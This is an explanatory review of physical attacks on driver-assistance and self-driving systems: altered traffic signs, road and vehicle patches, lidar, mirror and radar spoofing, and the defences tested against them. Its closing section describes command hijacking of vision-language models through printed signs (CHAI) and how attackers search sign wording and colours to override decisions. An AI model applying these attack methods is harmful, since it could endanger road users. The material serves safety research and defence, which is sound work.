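*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported that the altered signs did not fool two common detectors. Most of the original team responded with an attack designed for detectors, in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They targeted YOLO v2, which divides a picture into 361 cells and makes five predictions for each. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the stop-sign scores of all 1,805 predictions below the detection threshold.

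Outdoors, stickers hid the sign from the detector in 63.5% of frames, and a poster covering the whole sign hid it in 72.5%. Against a second detector that the researchers had not used to design the poster, its success rate fell from 85.9% in the laboratory to 40.2% outdoors. The team left tests on real autonomous vehicles to later work.

### What the car does with a wrong reading

Some early tests used commercial products. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers used a drone with a projector to show false speed signs to a Mobileye, a driver-assistance camera that can be added to an existing car. In the demonstration in Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above*, the displayed limit jumped from 30 to 90 km/h. The car's speed didn't change, because this Mobileye model only informs the driver.

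Technicians at the security company McAfee stuck electrical tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and its cruise control accelerated, Beene (2020) reported for Bloomberg. The researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, and McAfee said the problem wasn't a serious risk to motorists. The attack was much simpler than the stop-sign stickers, since a 3 with a longer middle bar looks a bit like an 8.

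The two tests produced similar errors with different consequences. A wrong speed limit on a display matters if the driver believes it, and most drivers would probably notice that 90 km/h is absurd on a narrow campus street. Cruise control that follows the wrong limit changes the car's speed before anyone has judged whether the limit makes sense.

The University of Maryland's *Physical adversarial examples could deceive an autonomous vehicle's traffic sign recognition system* describes a later demonstration that hid a speed limit sign from one brand-new vehicle. Success on a single car doesn't show how many other cars have the same weakness.

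### Thirty combinations, two successes

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of traffic sign attacks on cars that are on sale. The team, from the University of California, Irvine, presented it at the NDSS security symposium in early 2025. They tested attacks from earlier papers on four car models, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Some of the attacks keep the system from detecting a real sign, and others make it detect a sign that isn't there.

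The researchers designed these transfer attacks on public models, without knowing the carmakers' models. They drove each car at 5 mph on a rooftop and judged success by whether its display showed the right sign.

Two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers. The Maryland attack failed on all four cars.

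The low average success rate obscures a serious weakness in one car, where an attack on one sign-reading function worked every time. It would presumably work as well on other cars of the same model with the same software. For an attacker who wants to harm a particular person and can see what that person drives, this result matters much more than the average. Someone who puts a sticker on a random sign to affect any passing car would usually fail.

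UC Irvine (2025) announced the study with a warning about "unpredictable and possibly hazardous operations". The evidence doesn't go that far, because the researchers measured what the cars displayed, not how they drove. The tests were also slow, which kept the sign in each car's view for an unusually long time. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph and a little over two seconds at 30 mph. The longer view may have made real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to pass off as real.

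Wang and colleagues attribute the failed attacks to how the cars handle a sign after detecting it. They ruled out the possibility that the attacks failed because the cars were reading speed limits and stop signs from a stored map, which stickers can't change. A map would be unlikely to include temporary signs on a rooftop.

### One detection can be enough

Many commercial sign-recognition systems store a detected sign and its position, and keep displaying the sign until the car has passed that point. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. For example, if a car detects a stop sign 40 metres ahead and a parked lorry then blocks the camera's view, the sign stays on the display. It would disappear if the system relied only on the latest frame.

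Carmakers presumably added this memory to cope with lorries, glare and the occasional missed frame. It also means that an attack to hide a real sign must succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign, because a single correct detection stores it, whereas an attack to create a false sign needs to succeed only once.

The paper therefore proposes two system-level measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear. If $p_i$ is the chance that the attack works at moment $i$, and the moments are independent, the idea behind them comes down to

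$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i,\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose a car remembers a sign after detecting it once. Over ten independent moments, an attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each moment keeps it hidden throughout with a probability of $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. An attack that creates a false sign only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once with a probability of $1-0.9^{10}$, about 65%. The false sign is therefore the bigger threat to this car, even though the hiding attack is nine times as successful by the usual measure, the success rate at each moment.

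As in the earlier braking example, real frames aren't independent. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would still succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. A real drive probably falls between that case and full independence.

In the 2018 test, stickers hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in 63.5% of outdoor frames. The detector still found the sign in the other 36.5%, and a car with spatial memorisation would have needed only one of those frames to remember the sign.

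Wang and colleagues rescored existing attacks with the new measures, using models that the attacker knew completely. One attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and another's from 47.5% to 5.2%. A third fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, so it remained a real threat. These falls are roughly what the formula would give for four to six independent moments. The first two attacks did badly even with full knowledge of the model, so lack of access to the right model cannot be the only reason for the poor results on cars.

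Spatial memorisation doesn't fully explain why attacks failed on the cars. One of the four cars didn't have it, and another had it but was still vulnerable. Differences between the public models and the carmakers' own must account for some of the failures. Adding spatial memorisation may therefore not make a car safe, and an attack that works on a public detector may not work on a car.

### Newer attacks, and how many reached a car

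False signs have since become easier to disguise. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to design posters that a detector mistakes for traffic signs. DiffSign starts from a description of a sign with its wording replaced by something else, such as a ghost. It then adjusts the generated picture until a public detector detects the sign, while a second model keeps the picture close to the description.

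Earlier methods changed individual pixels and often worked only on the model that the attacker had used. In digital tests, one such pattern fooled the detector it was made with 98.6% of the time, but usually fooled others less than 5% of the time. DiffSign fooled eight detectors 82.7% of the time on average. The researchers don't know why its pictures transfer so well, but removing a sign's shape or colour from the description weakened the attack more than removing its text. It seems that detectors rely heavily on shape and colour, while people rely on words.

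In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained the real sign, so most would not be fooled as the detector was. But only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a driver might well notice such a poster, though perhaps without guessing its purpose.

Ma and colleagues also tested two production cars, whose brands they withheld because of the vulnerability. One of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs, so they used a false 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on one car, a false "children crossing" sign. They drove past ten times in each arrangement while a passenger in the back watched the displays. Between runs, they drove away from the site to clear the car's memory, so that a sign remembered from one run wouldn't count as a success in the next. The false signs appeared on the displays 97% of the time.

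This rate is far higher than the 6.67% from the earlier study, but the two figures measure different things. All of DiffSign's attacks create false signs, which is the easier task against a car that remembers what it has detected. The tests also covered only two cars and a couple of signs.

No one showed the cars reacting, either. The researchers tested unnecessary stops in a driving simulator, where a DiffSign stop sign stopped the vehicle in all ten trials and three versions of older attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range, because the simulated car detected DiffSign from much further away. In a separate comparison on real video, an older pattern worked only within about 15 metres, which a car doing 50 km/h covers in just over a second. A single late detection can therefore put a false sign on the dashboard without leaving the car enough time to stop.

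Other recent attacks have not got as far as a car on sale:

- Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, interfered with signs using near-infrared light, which people can't see but cameras may record. They tested 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres. An attacker could switch the pattern on remotely, which would leave nothing on the sign for an inspector to find later.
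- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) put patches along the edges of signs, and tested them on recognition models using A4 prints much smaller than real signs.
- A method called AdvWT makes altered signs look naturally worn. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, it fooled some small networks almost every time. The researchers tried it on eight kinds of recognition model.

An attack that fools a detector may not change how the vehicle drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patches that a detector mistook for stop signs, and could walk alongside the vehicle to keep the patches in view. In several cases the detector reported a stop sign much of the time, but the vehicle didn't stop. The paper leaves the reason to future work. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also cites earlier research in which attacks that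 made over 70% of detections fail had no effect on a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

### Making the model harder to fool

Training can help a model read an altered sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested this on a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary networks, each shown the sign from four distances, read it correctly in six of 16 cases. After training with the paper's method, they read it correctly in 12. But the photographs were taken from less than five metres away, and the attacker had not adapted the bars to the improved models.

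When such defences fail, it is usually because the attacker has adapted to them, so some researchers look for defences that they can prove will work. A certified defence guarantees that no patch up to a given size can change the model's answer for a particular picture. PatchCleanser, one such method, covers different parts of the picture with one and then two masks. If the model gives the right answer for every position of the two masks, the picture is certified, because at least one mask position would cover the patch wherever an attacker put it.

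This method works poorly on traffic signs because a mask large enough to cover a patch may also cover the digits. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of pictures in a standard collection of signs. Training the models with masks in mind raised this to between 53.5% and 60.0%, which still leaves at least 40% of the pictures without a guarantee. The models' accuracy on pictures with actual adversarial patches rose from about 73–75% to 81–86%. The guarantee also covers only patches on real signs, not posters that a model mistakes for signs.

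### Checking that a sign makes sense

A consistency check compares what a picture seems to mean with the features that led the detector to its answer. Ma and colleagues tested one, ContraNet, on their own false signs. It caught the signs without text but missed those with text, even when people might not have been able to read the text.

They suggest making detectors pay more attention to text. An attacker would then have to put readable words or digits on the poster, and people would see that it was a fake sign. This seems promising against false signs, but it would do little against McAfee's tape, which altered the digits on a sign so that they still looked like a proper speed limit.

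Looking for suspicious patches works less well. The strongest of three patch detectors cut DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. The mildest preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through.

### How much a car should remember

Since one detection is enough to store a false sign, an obvious fix is to require several. In the earlier example, with ten independent moments, this is the effect:

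| Detections needed before the system stores a sign | Real sign stays hidden | False sign gets stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
| 3 | 93% | 7% |

Requiring three detections almost always stops the false-sign attack, but it also lets the hiding attack succeed almost every time. The real trade-off will be less clear-cut because detections at different moments aren't independent.

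A carmaker could set a different rule for each kind of sign. Missing a stop sign may cause a collision at a junction, so the car might warn the driver after a single detection. A higher speed limit is rarely urgent, so the car can wait for several clear readings before accelerating. Neither rule helps if the car misreads an altered sign the same way from every distance, as it might with the taped 35 sign.

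### When the map is wrong

Stored map data is a fairly independent check on the camera, because a sticker on a sign doesn't alter it. If the map gives a limit of 30 and the camera reads 80, the mismatch is a reason for the car not to speed up. If the map lists a stop sign, the car can also warn the driver when an attack hides the sign from the camera.

The map can be out of date, though, and then the car has to choose between two sources without knowing which is right. The table shows what three simple rules would do, with limits in km/h:

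| Situation | Map | Camera | Follow the camera | Follow the map | Use the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False 5 sign beside a 50 road | 50 | 5 | Far too slow | Correct | Far too slow |
| A 30 sign altered to read 80 | 30 | 80 | Too fast | Correct | Correct |
| New roadworks with a limit of 30 | 50 | 30 | Correct | Too fast | Correct |
| The same roadworks, with the sign hidden | 50 | None | Too fast | Too fast | Too fast |
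| Limit recently raised from 50 to 80 | 50 | 80 | Correct | Too slow | Too slow |

Following the map prevents both attacks that involve a false reading, but the car then ignores a genuine roadworks sign, where people may be working just ahead. Following the lower limit is safer for those workers, but it leaves the car vulnerable to the false 5 km/h sign, and a car that suddenly slows to walking pace on a fast road may be hit from behind.

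No rule in the table handles the hidden roadworks sign, because the camera misses it and the map doesn't have it yet. Hiding attacks would therefore do the most damage when they target temporary signs, since a car depends most on its camera or its driver to notice them. A frequently updated map would reduce the risk, but the car would then also depend on whoever supplies the updates.

The choice of rule matters less if the car responds cautiously when the limits differ. It can show both limits and keep its current speed until the driver confirms an increase. If a limit is unexpectedly low, it can alert the driver and slow down gradually. Emergency braking should remain separate, so that a false or hidden speed sign can't trigger it or switch it off. McAfee's Tesla would still have wrongly displayed an 85 mph limit, but it would have stayed at its original speed until the driver confirmed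 the increase.

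## Lane keeping and following distance: road and vehicle patches against braking safeguards

A driver-assistance system estimates the lane's shape and the distance to the car ahead, and the car acts on these estimates many times a second. Errors in them matter more than a misread speed limit, which may only change a number on the dashboard. Lane centring uses the lane estimate to steer, while adaptive cruise control uses the distance estimate to hold a chosen speed and keep a safe gap. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if a collision seems close. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when the system gets something wrong.

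### From an estimate to the wheels and brakes

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how adaptive cruise control works. A neural network estimates the distance and relative speed of the car ahead from camera images, and some systems combine this with radar. A planner then works out several possible speeds for the next few seconds and picks the safest. A controller turns the chosen speeds into throttle or brake commands. In OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can add to their cars, the camera supplies 20 frames a second and the controller issues a command every 10 milliseconds.

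If the network overestimates the gap to the vehicle ahead, the car speeds up or brakes too late. An attacker therefore gains little by making the network mistake a lorry for a bus if it still estimates the distance correctly.

For steering, the network estimates the curvature of the path ahead, which is 1 divided by the radius of the bend. The controller converts this into a steering angle. A false curvature estimate makes the car turn on a straight road or drive straight on at a bend.

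Researchers attacked lane centring first. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab tested a Tesla with stickers on the road surface, and in 2021 the paper *Dirty Road Can Attack* presented a road patch that looks like dirt. Zhou and colleagues point out that neither work considered the driver, and that only the 2021 paper considered emergency braking. Another team attacked cruise control with a large patch on the back of a truck. The patch was easy to notice, and the attacker needed a truck in front of every victim.

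Zhou and colleagues instead used malware in the car to alter the camera images before the network received them. The attacker has to break into the car's software once, but the malware can then adjust its pattern to every frame. With no safeguards active, the attack succeeded in every simulated run of four high-risk situations.

### The OpenPilot study

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested how well safeguards work once an attack has fooled the network. They ran OpenPilot in a driving simulator, with the car travelling at 50 mph and starting 60 or 230 metres behind another car. They used six situations that US crash statistics identify as dangerous, and first ran each one 20 times without an attack:

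| What happens ahead | Crashes without an attack (of 20) |
|---|---|
| The car ahead holds 30 mph | 0 |
| It speeds up from 30 to 40 mph | 0 |
| It slows from 40 to 30 mph | 1 |
| It brakes suddenly to a stop | 10 |
| Another car cuts in | 1 |
| The nearer of two cars changes lane | 0 |

The researchers simulated the attacks without real patches or cars. They imitated a patch on the car ahead by adding an error to the network's distance estimate. The error was 10 metres when the true gap was under 80 metres, 15 metres when it was under 25, and 38 metres when it was under 20. They imitated a patch on the road by changing the curvature estimate by 3%. A third attack combined the two.

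The results therefore don't show how often a printed patch would work. The distance errors also came from Zhou and colleagues' malware, which adapts to each frame. A fixed pattern on a truck might cause smaller errors because it can't adapt in this way.

Without safeguards, all 360 attacked runs ended in an accident. Chen and colleagues then added three kinds of protection:

- **Emergency braking.** One version used the same false distance as the cruise control. The other had its own sensor, which the attack didn't affect.
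- **Command limits.** The software blocked any command to accelerate by more than 2 m/s² or slow down by more than 3.5 m/s².
- **A simulated driver.** The driver braked or steered back into the lane 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger.

This table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
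| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| AEB using the false distance | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| All three, AEB using the false distance | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| All three, AEB with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

The team also tried a neural network that took over the controls when OpenPilot's commands looked wrong. It prevented only 23% to 40% of accidents, even though it received correct sensor data. Under the distance attack, the network avoided nearly all collisions with the vehicle ahead, but in 66% of runs the OpenPilot car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

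### Why the emergency brake needs its own sensor

The brake in the study follows a simple rule:

$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

It compares this time with three thresholds: the car's own speed in metres per second divided by 3.8, 5.8 and 9.8. At 50 mph (22.4 m/s), it brakes at 90% of full force when the time is below 5.9 seconds, 95% below 3.9 seconds and 100% below 2.3 seconds.

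Suppose the car is doing 50 mph behind another doing 30, so the gap shrinks by 8.9 metres a second. With the study's errors, and if neither car has changed speed, the brake would respond like this:

| True gap | True time | Correct braking | Gap with the error | Calculated time | Actual braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4.5 s | 90% | 50 m | 5.6 s | 90% |
| 24 m | 2.7 s | 95% | 39 m | 4.4 s | 90% |
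| 19 m | 2.1 s | 100% | 57 m | 6.4 s | None |

At 40 metres, the 10-metre error is too small to prevent braking. A 38-metre error would prevent it, because the estimated gap would be 78 metres, or 8.7 seconds, but the study used an error that large only at close range.

The cruise control will often have slowed the car before it gets this close, which makes the false reading more dangerous. If the car is doing about 37 mph and closing at 3 metres a second, a true gap of 6 metres leaves two seconds before impact, and the brake should apply 95% braking. The false gap of 44 metres gives nearly 15 seconds, so the brake does not activate. In the study, the brake that relied on the same false distance activated in only 19% of runs. Once the gap was down to about two metres, OpenPilot could no longer detect the car ahead and accelerated into it.

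The brake with its own sensor measured the true distance and prevented every accident in the distance attack, including when the car ahead stopped suddenly. Half of those sudden-stop runs had ended in a crash even without an attack.

Many real cars may not have this protection. Chen and colleagues note that some emergency brakes rely on the same network as the cruise control, and that some vehicles turn off emergency braking while driver assistance is on. Buyers can't easily tell whether their car has the protection.

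Command limits do little against a false distance because the car responds to it with ordinary commands. Accelerating gently towards a car that seems to be 57 metres away is well within the limits. The limits are more useful against a fault or an intruder that orders violent braking. The researchers didn't test them alone, so their separate effect is unclear.

The driver is an independent safeguard, since a patch that fools the network doesn't change how far away the truck looks through the windscreen. But the driver takes time to react. At a closing speed of 8.9 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 22 metres during a 2.5-second reaction, and by another 6 metres while firm braking at 7 m/s² slows the car to the speed of the vehicle ahead. The driver therefore has to notice the danger when the gap is still at least 28 metres, but might reasonably expect the car to brake by itself at that point.

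### Why steering attacks are harder to stop

Even with its own sensor, emergency braking prevented only 41% of the accidents caused by false curvature, and that was partly luck. The brake activated because the car was speeding towards the vehicle ahead, and the car stopped before leaving the lane. The brake would not have activated on an empty road.

A steering error also leaves less time. Suppose a car on a straight road starts to follow a false bend with curvature $\kappa$. At speed $v$, its sideways drift after $t$ seconds is roughly

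$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa v^2 t^2$$

For a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, $\kappa$ is 0.002. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 0.85 metres of room on each side. At 50 mph, it drifts that far in 1.3 seconds. After 2.5 seconds, when the average driver in the study begins to respond, it has drifted 3.1 metres, into the next lane.

The front wheels need to turn by only about a third of a degree to cause this. Many real bends require the same angle, so a limit on steering commands that blocked it would also prevent the car from following those bends.

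The simulated driver prevented many more accidents when it reacted faster. With a one-second reaction time, it prevented 78% of the accidents from false curvature, compared with 48% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5 seconds. Reaction time mattered less for false distances, where the prevention rate fell from 53% at one second to 40% at 2.5 seconds. Slippery roads made steering accidents especially hard to prevent. With a driver, command limits and the weaker emergency brake, the prevention rate for false curvature fell from 47% on a normal road to 18% at a quarter of the usual grip.

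The safeguards can also interfere with each other. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but all three safeguards together prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver and can't steer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and command limits together prevented only 38% of accidents without any emergency brake.

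Checking the lane the camera detects against a detailed map might help more, but the car would need to know its own position very precisely. Self-driving cars often get this from lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an attack on this method using false laser pulses. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack shifted the estimated position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane, with all three positioning methods tested.

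### Planners that choose a whole path

Some newer self-driving models plan a path directly from camera images, without a separate rule for lane keeping or following distance. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of them. These planners start with a fixed set of possible paths, score each one using the images, and choose the one with the highest score. If a path that slows down scores 0.51 and one that continues at speed scores 0.49, a small change to the images may reverse the choice.

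The attack searches for changes to the camera image that make specific kinds of bad driving more likely, such as moving forward regardless of traffic or drifting out of the lane. This works better than trying to increase the model's error in general. When the researchers changed each pixel of the front camera's image by up to 3% of its range, a planner called DiffusionDrive chose a path that led to a collision in 38% of cases, up from 1%. An earlier attack with the same pixel limit but a more general aim reached 21%.

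A patch is harder to design because one pattern has to work in many different scenes. Bouzidi and colleagues made a universal patch for each planner and pasted it over half the outline of a nearby vehicle in recorded driving images. They then measured how often the chosen path led to an unsafe time to collision:

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
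| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 9.3% | 10.9% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The rise from 4.9% to 22.8% is serious, but it applies to only one planner, and a random pattern covering the vehicle accounts for a small part of it. The attacker also knew each model's weights. Nobody printed the patch or drove past it, so the effects of distance, glare and a car's other safeguards remain untested.

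GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense score each path partly on whether it is likely to cause a collision. An attacker can change this collision score too, because it comes from the same images as everything else. The researchers recommend a separate safety check between the planner and the controls. An emergency brake with its own radar would be one such check.

### Flashing lights and disturbed cameras

Camera-based detection can also fail without a carefully designed pattern. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through seven driver-assistance cameras, including a Tesla Model 3's, and ran four public detectors on the footage. In two frames from the Tesla camera, one detector's confidence that a car was present was 98% with the lights off and 3% with them on.

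In another test, detection confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in time with the flashes. The effect was worst in the dark. Software that follows objects from one frame to the next didn't make up for the missed detections, although some cars can keep a traffic sign in memory after detecting it once.

The researchers bought their lights online, and an attacker could do the same. They built a partial fix that removes the flare from each image and adds a second detector trained on pictures of emergency lights. It raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20 and was fast enough to use while driving.

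Sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles prompted the research by Feldman and colleagues, who treat the crashes as accidents, not attacks. Driver distraction was a primary cause, and the technical cause is still unknown. The researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, so they couldn't show that flashing lights were responsible. The US road safety regulator told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to emergency lights.

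None of these studies of patches, lights and false sensor signals traces a road crash to a deliberate attack. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because an attacker could remove a patch or a transmitter before investigators arrived.

A car could also look for signs that something is interfering with its cameras. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated three attacks: sound that shakes the camera's stabiliser and blurs the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and small pixel changes that create ghost objects. Blurring every frame cut one driving model's score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one frame in 11, about twice a second, cut it to 36. The score of a second model, which had a built-in safety controller, fell only from 74 to 70 under the lighter attack, but this model was so cautious that it ran out of time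 even without an attack.

Their detector, AD², compares the overlapping views of three cameras and looks for sudden changes between frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test examples, but it had been trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the attacker didn't try to evade it. The researchers didn't test it on patches or emergency lights. A patch on a truck would probably be hard to detect this way, because it is a real object that looks consistent across cameras and frames.

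### Whether an attacker can fool the second sensor

The distance attack failed completely against a brake with its own sensor, but Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't reach that sensor. According to Zhou and colleagues, most emergency brakes combine a camera with radar. Driverless taxis also depend heavily on lidar. Researchers have fooled both radar and lidar, though under conditions that don't always resemble a normal road.

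*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a roadside device that tracks an approaching car's lidar and fires laser pulses at it from up to 110 metres away. In a test, a person drove the car at 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack hid the pedestrian from the lidar's detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, so a car that relied on this detector would probably brake too late.

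In a separate test, a small self-driving vehicle under attack hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h. Without the attack, it had stopped seven metres short. The team also made the vehicle stop for a nonexistent wall while it was travelling at 15 km/h. They didn't test the brakes of a production car, and their equipment was expensive and needed a straight, flat road. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, adds that hiding an object leads to a collision only if the car gives lidar more weight than its other sensors and the attack continues without much interruption.

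Newer lidars are harder to fool. Some vary the timing of their pulses at random, which stops an attacker from placing a false object precisely. Others send pulses with a particular spacing and ignore reflections that don't match. Sato and colleagues bypassed the second defence every time at 60 km/h when the pedestrian was more than 40 metres away. Between 20 and 30 metres the success rate was 50%, but this figure is hard to interpret because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack.

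Neither defence should stop an attack with mirrors, because the lidar receives its own genuine pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), Yahia, Alla and colleagues used about $60 worth of mirrors. If a mirror 10 metres from the car reflects the beam onto a wall five metres from the mirror, the lidar registers a false object 15 metres away, directly behind the mirror. Such false objects triggered emergency braking in a real test vehicle. A mirror can also hide an object, such as a traffic cone, by reflecting the beam away from it.

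**Radar.** A typical car radar sends a signal whose frequency rises steadily, and compares each echo with the signal it is sending at that moment. The further the echo has travelled, the bigger the difference in frequency, $\Delta f$:

$$d = \frac{c\,\Delta f}{2S}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $S$ is how fast the frequency rises. If an attacker returns a signal that makes $\Delta f$ 50% larger, a car 30 metres away also appears at 45 metres. The attacker still has to drown out the true echo, or the radar will detect both. The false speed also has to match the false distance, because the radar measures speed separately. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes a system that can falsify distance and speed at once.

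*MadRadar* (2026) describes a system that works out an unfamiliar radar's settings in real time and then attacks it. According to Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, the team demonstrated the system on real radars in cars moving at road speeds, and it could make a car ahead seem to change course. The researchers recommend randomly changing the radar's settings.

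UC San Diego's *Team develops new attacker device to improve autonomous car safety* describes mmSpoof, a device that also needs no advance knowledge of the victim's radar. One of its designers says anyone could build it from parts already on sale.

The simulated attack in Xiao, Zhou and Yan's *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* placed false objects at chosen angles, with average errors of 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in direction. At 50 metres, an error of 2.67 degrees moves the object about 2.3 metres sideways, so an obstacle meant for the middle of the victim's lane could end up in the next one.

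A second sensor still helps, because an attacker with only a patch can't change what it measures. But someone driving the truck ahead could carry both a patch and a radar transmitter. Nobody seems to have published a test of that combination against a production car's emergency braking.

The effect of an attack also depends on how the car combines its sensors. If it brakes whenever either the camera or the radar detects an obstacle, a patch alone can't disable the brake, but a single false radar object can make the car stop in fast traffic. If it brakes only when both detect one, the false object has no effect, but hiding a real car ahead from one sensor is enough to prevent braking. A compromise would be to warn the driver and slow down gently when only one sensor detects an obstacle, and to brake fully when both do. Against a patch, this would give the driver an earlier warning and more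 time to stop, but it wouldn't match the 100% prevention in the study, where the brake could use full force even if only its own sensor detected an obstacle.

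## Vehicles and drones that obey printed words

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Given a car's camera view and a question about what to do next, it can output "brake" and a reason, and a controller then carries out the decision. Developers want these models for situations that are too rare to provide much training data. PlusAI (2026), which makes driving software for trucks, gives the examples of an unexpected road closure, an ambiguous hand signal from a construction worker and an unfamiliar field of debris. A model trained on a wide range of text and pictures may handle such a scene sensibly the first time.

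Vision-language models can also read text. The attacks on traffic signs made a detector misread or miss a sign, but a vision-language model may read a sign correctly and then give its words too much weight.

### How a sign becomes an instruction

The model's calculation has three parts:

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

The vision part $f_v$ turns the camera picture $I$ into lists of numbers, and $f_t$ does the same for the developer's prompt $p$. The language part $f_l$ takes in both and writes the decision $y$. Nothing in those numbers reliably marks the prompt as an instruction and the sign as part of the scene. This is indirect prompt injection, as in the calendar invitations that controlled Gemini, but the attacker's text arrives through a camera.

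A vehicle can't ignore all text. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe three street scenes with a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign steers the car away from a roadblock. In the second, it points to parking that the car doesn't need. In the third, an attacker put it up to send the car off a cliff. They call the problem trust boundary confusion, because the same kind of text can be a legitimate safety warning or an attack.

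### The search for a sign that works

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding signs that change the decisions of such models. The name stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that runs a physical machine.

Their attacker can put a sign or a screen where the camera will see it, but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the task and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model. The researchers argue that product documents often disclose such prompts, or that the prompts leak. That may be true of some products, but the researchers took their own driving and tracking prompts from published research, and a robotaxi company presumably guards its prompts better.

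Holding up a sign with an order on it often fails. In one example, the model still chose to stop for pedestrians when a sign told it to go. The same word in different colours made it proceed. The researchers therefore search for the wording and the appearance together:

$$\max_{\pi \,\in\, \mathcal{D}\times\Theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)) = y_i' \,\big]$$

The sign $\pi$ combines a phrase from a dictionary $\mathcal{D}$ with an appearance from $\Theta$. The function $g$ pastes the sign into picture $I_i$, and $y_i'$ is the decision the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 if the model makes that decision and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of $n$ pictures in which the sign works.

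The search has two stages. In the first, another language model proposes short phrases, learns which ones succeeded, and tries again until it has filled the dictionary. The researchers limited the dictionary to ten phrases to save queries. Even so, there are about 2.8 quadrillion combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, which is too many to try.

The second stage uses the cross-entropy method, which samples combinations at random, keeps the best and makes similar combinations more likely in the next round. If eight of the ten best signs share a phrase, for instance, the next round uses that phrase more often. The method needs no gradient, so it suits a model that the attacker can only query.

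### What the signs did

The team attacked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, in several tasks:

- **Drone landing.** The model had to choose the safer of two roofs, and the attacker put a sign on the dangerous one.
- **Driving.** The model answered the questions of DriveLM, a research driving system, about photographs of real streets, and then chose an action.
- **Aerial tracking.** A drone system called CloudTrack had to find a police car, and the attacker put lettering on a civilian one.
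- **A small robot car.** The car drove in a university corridor, with printed signs either on another vehicle or nearby.

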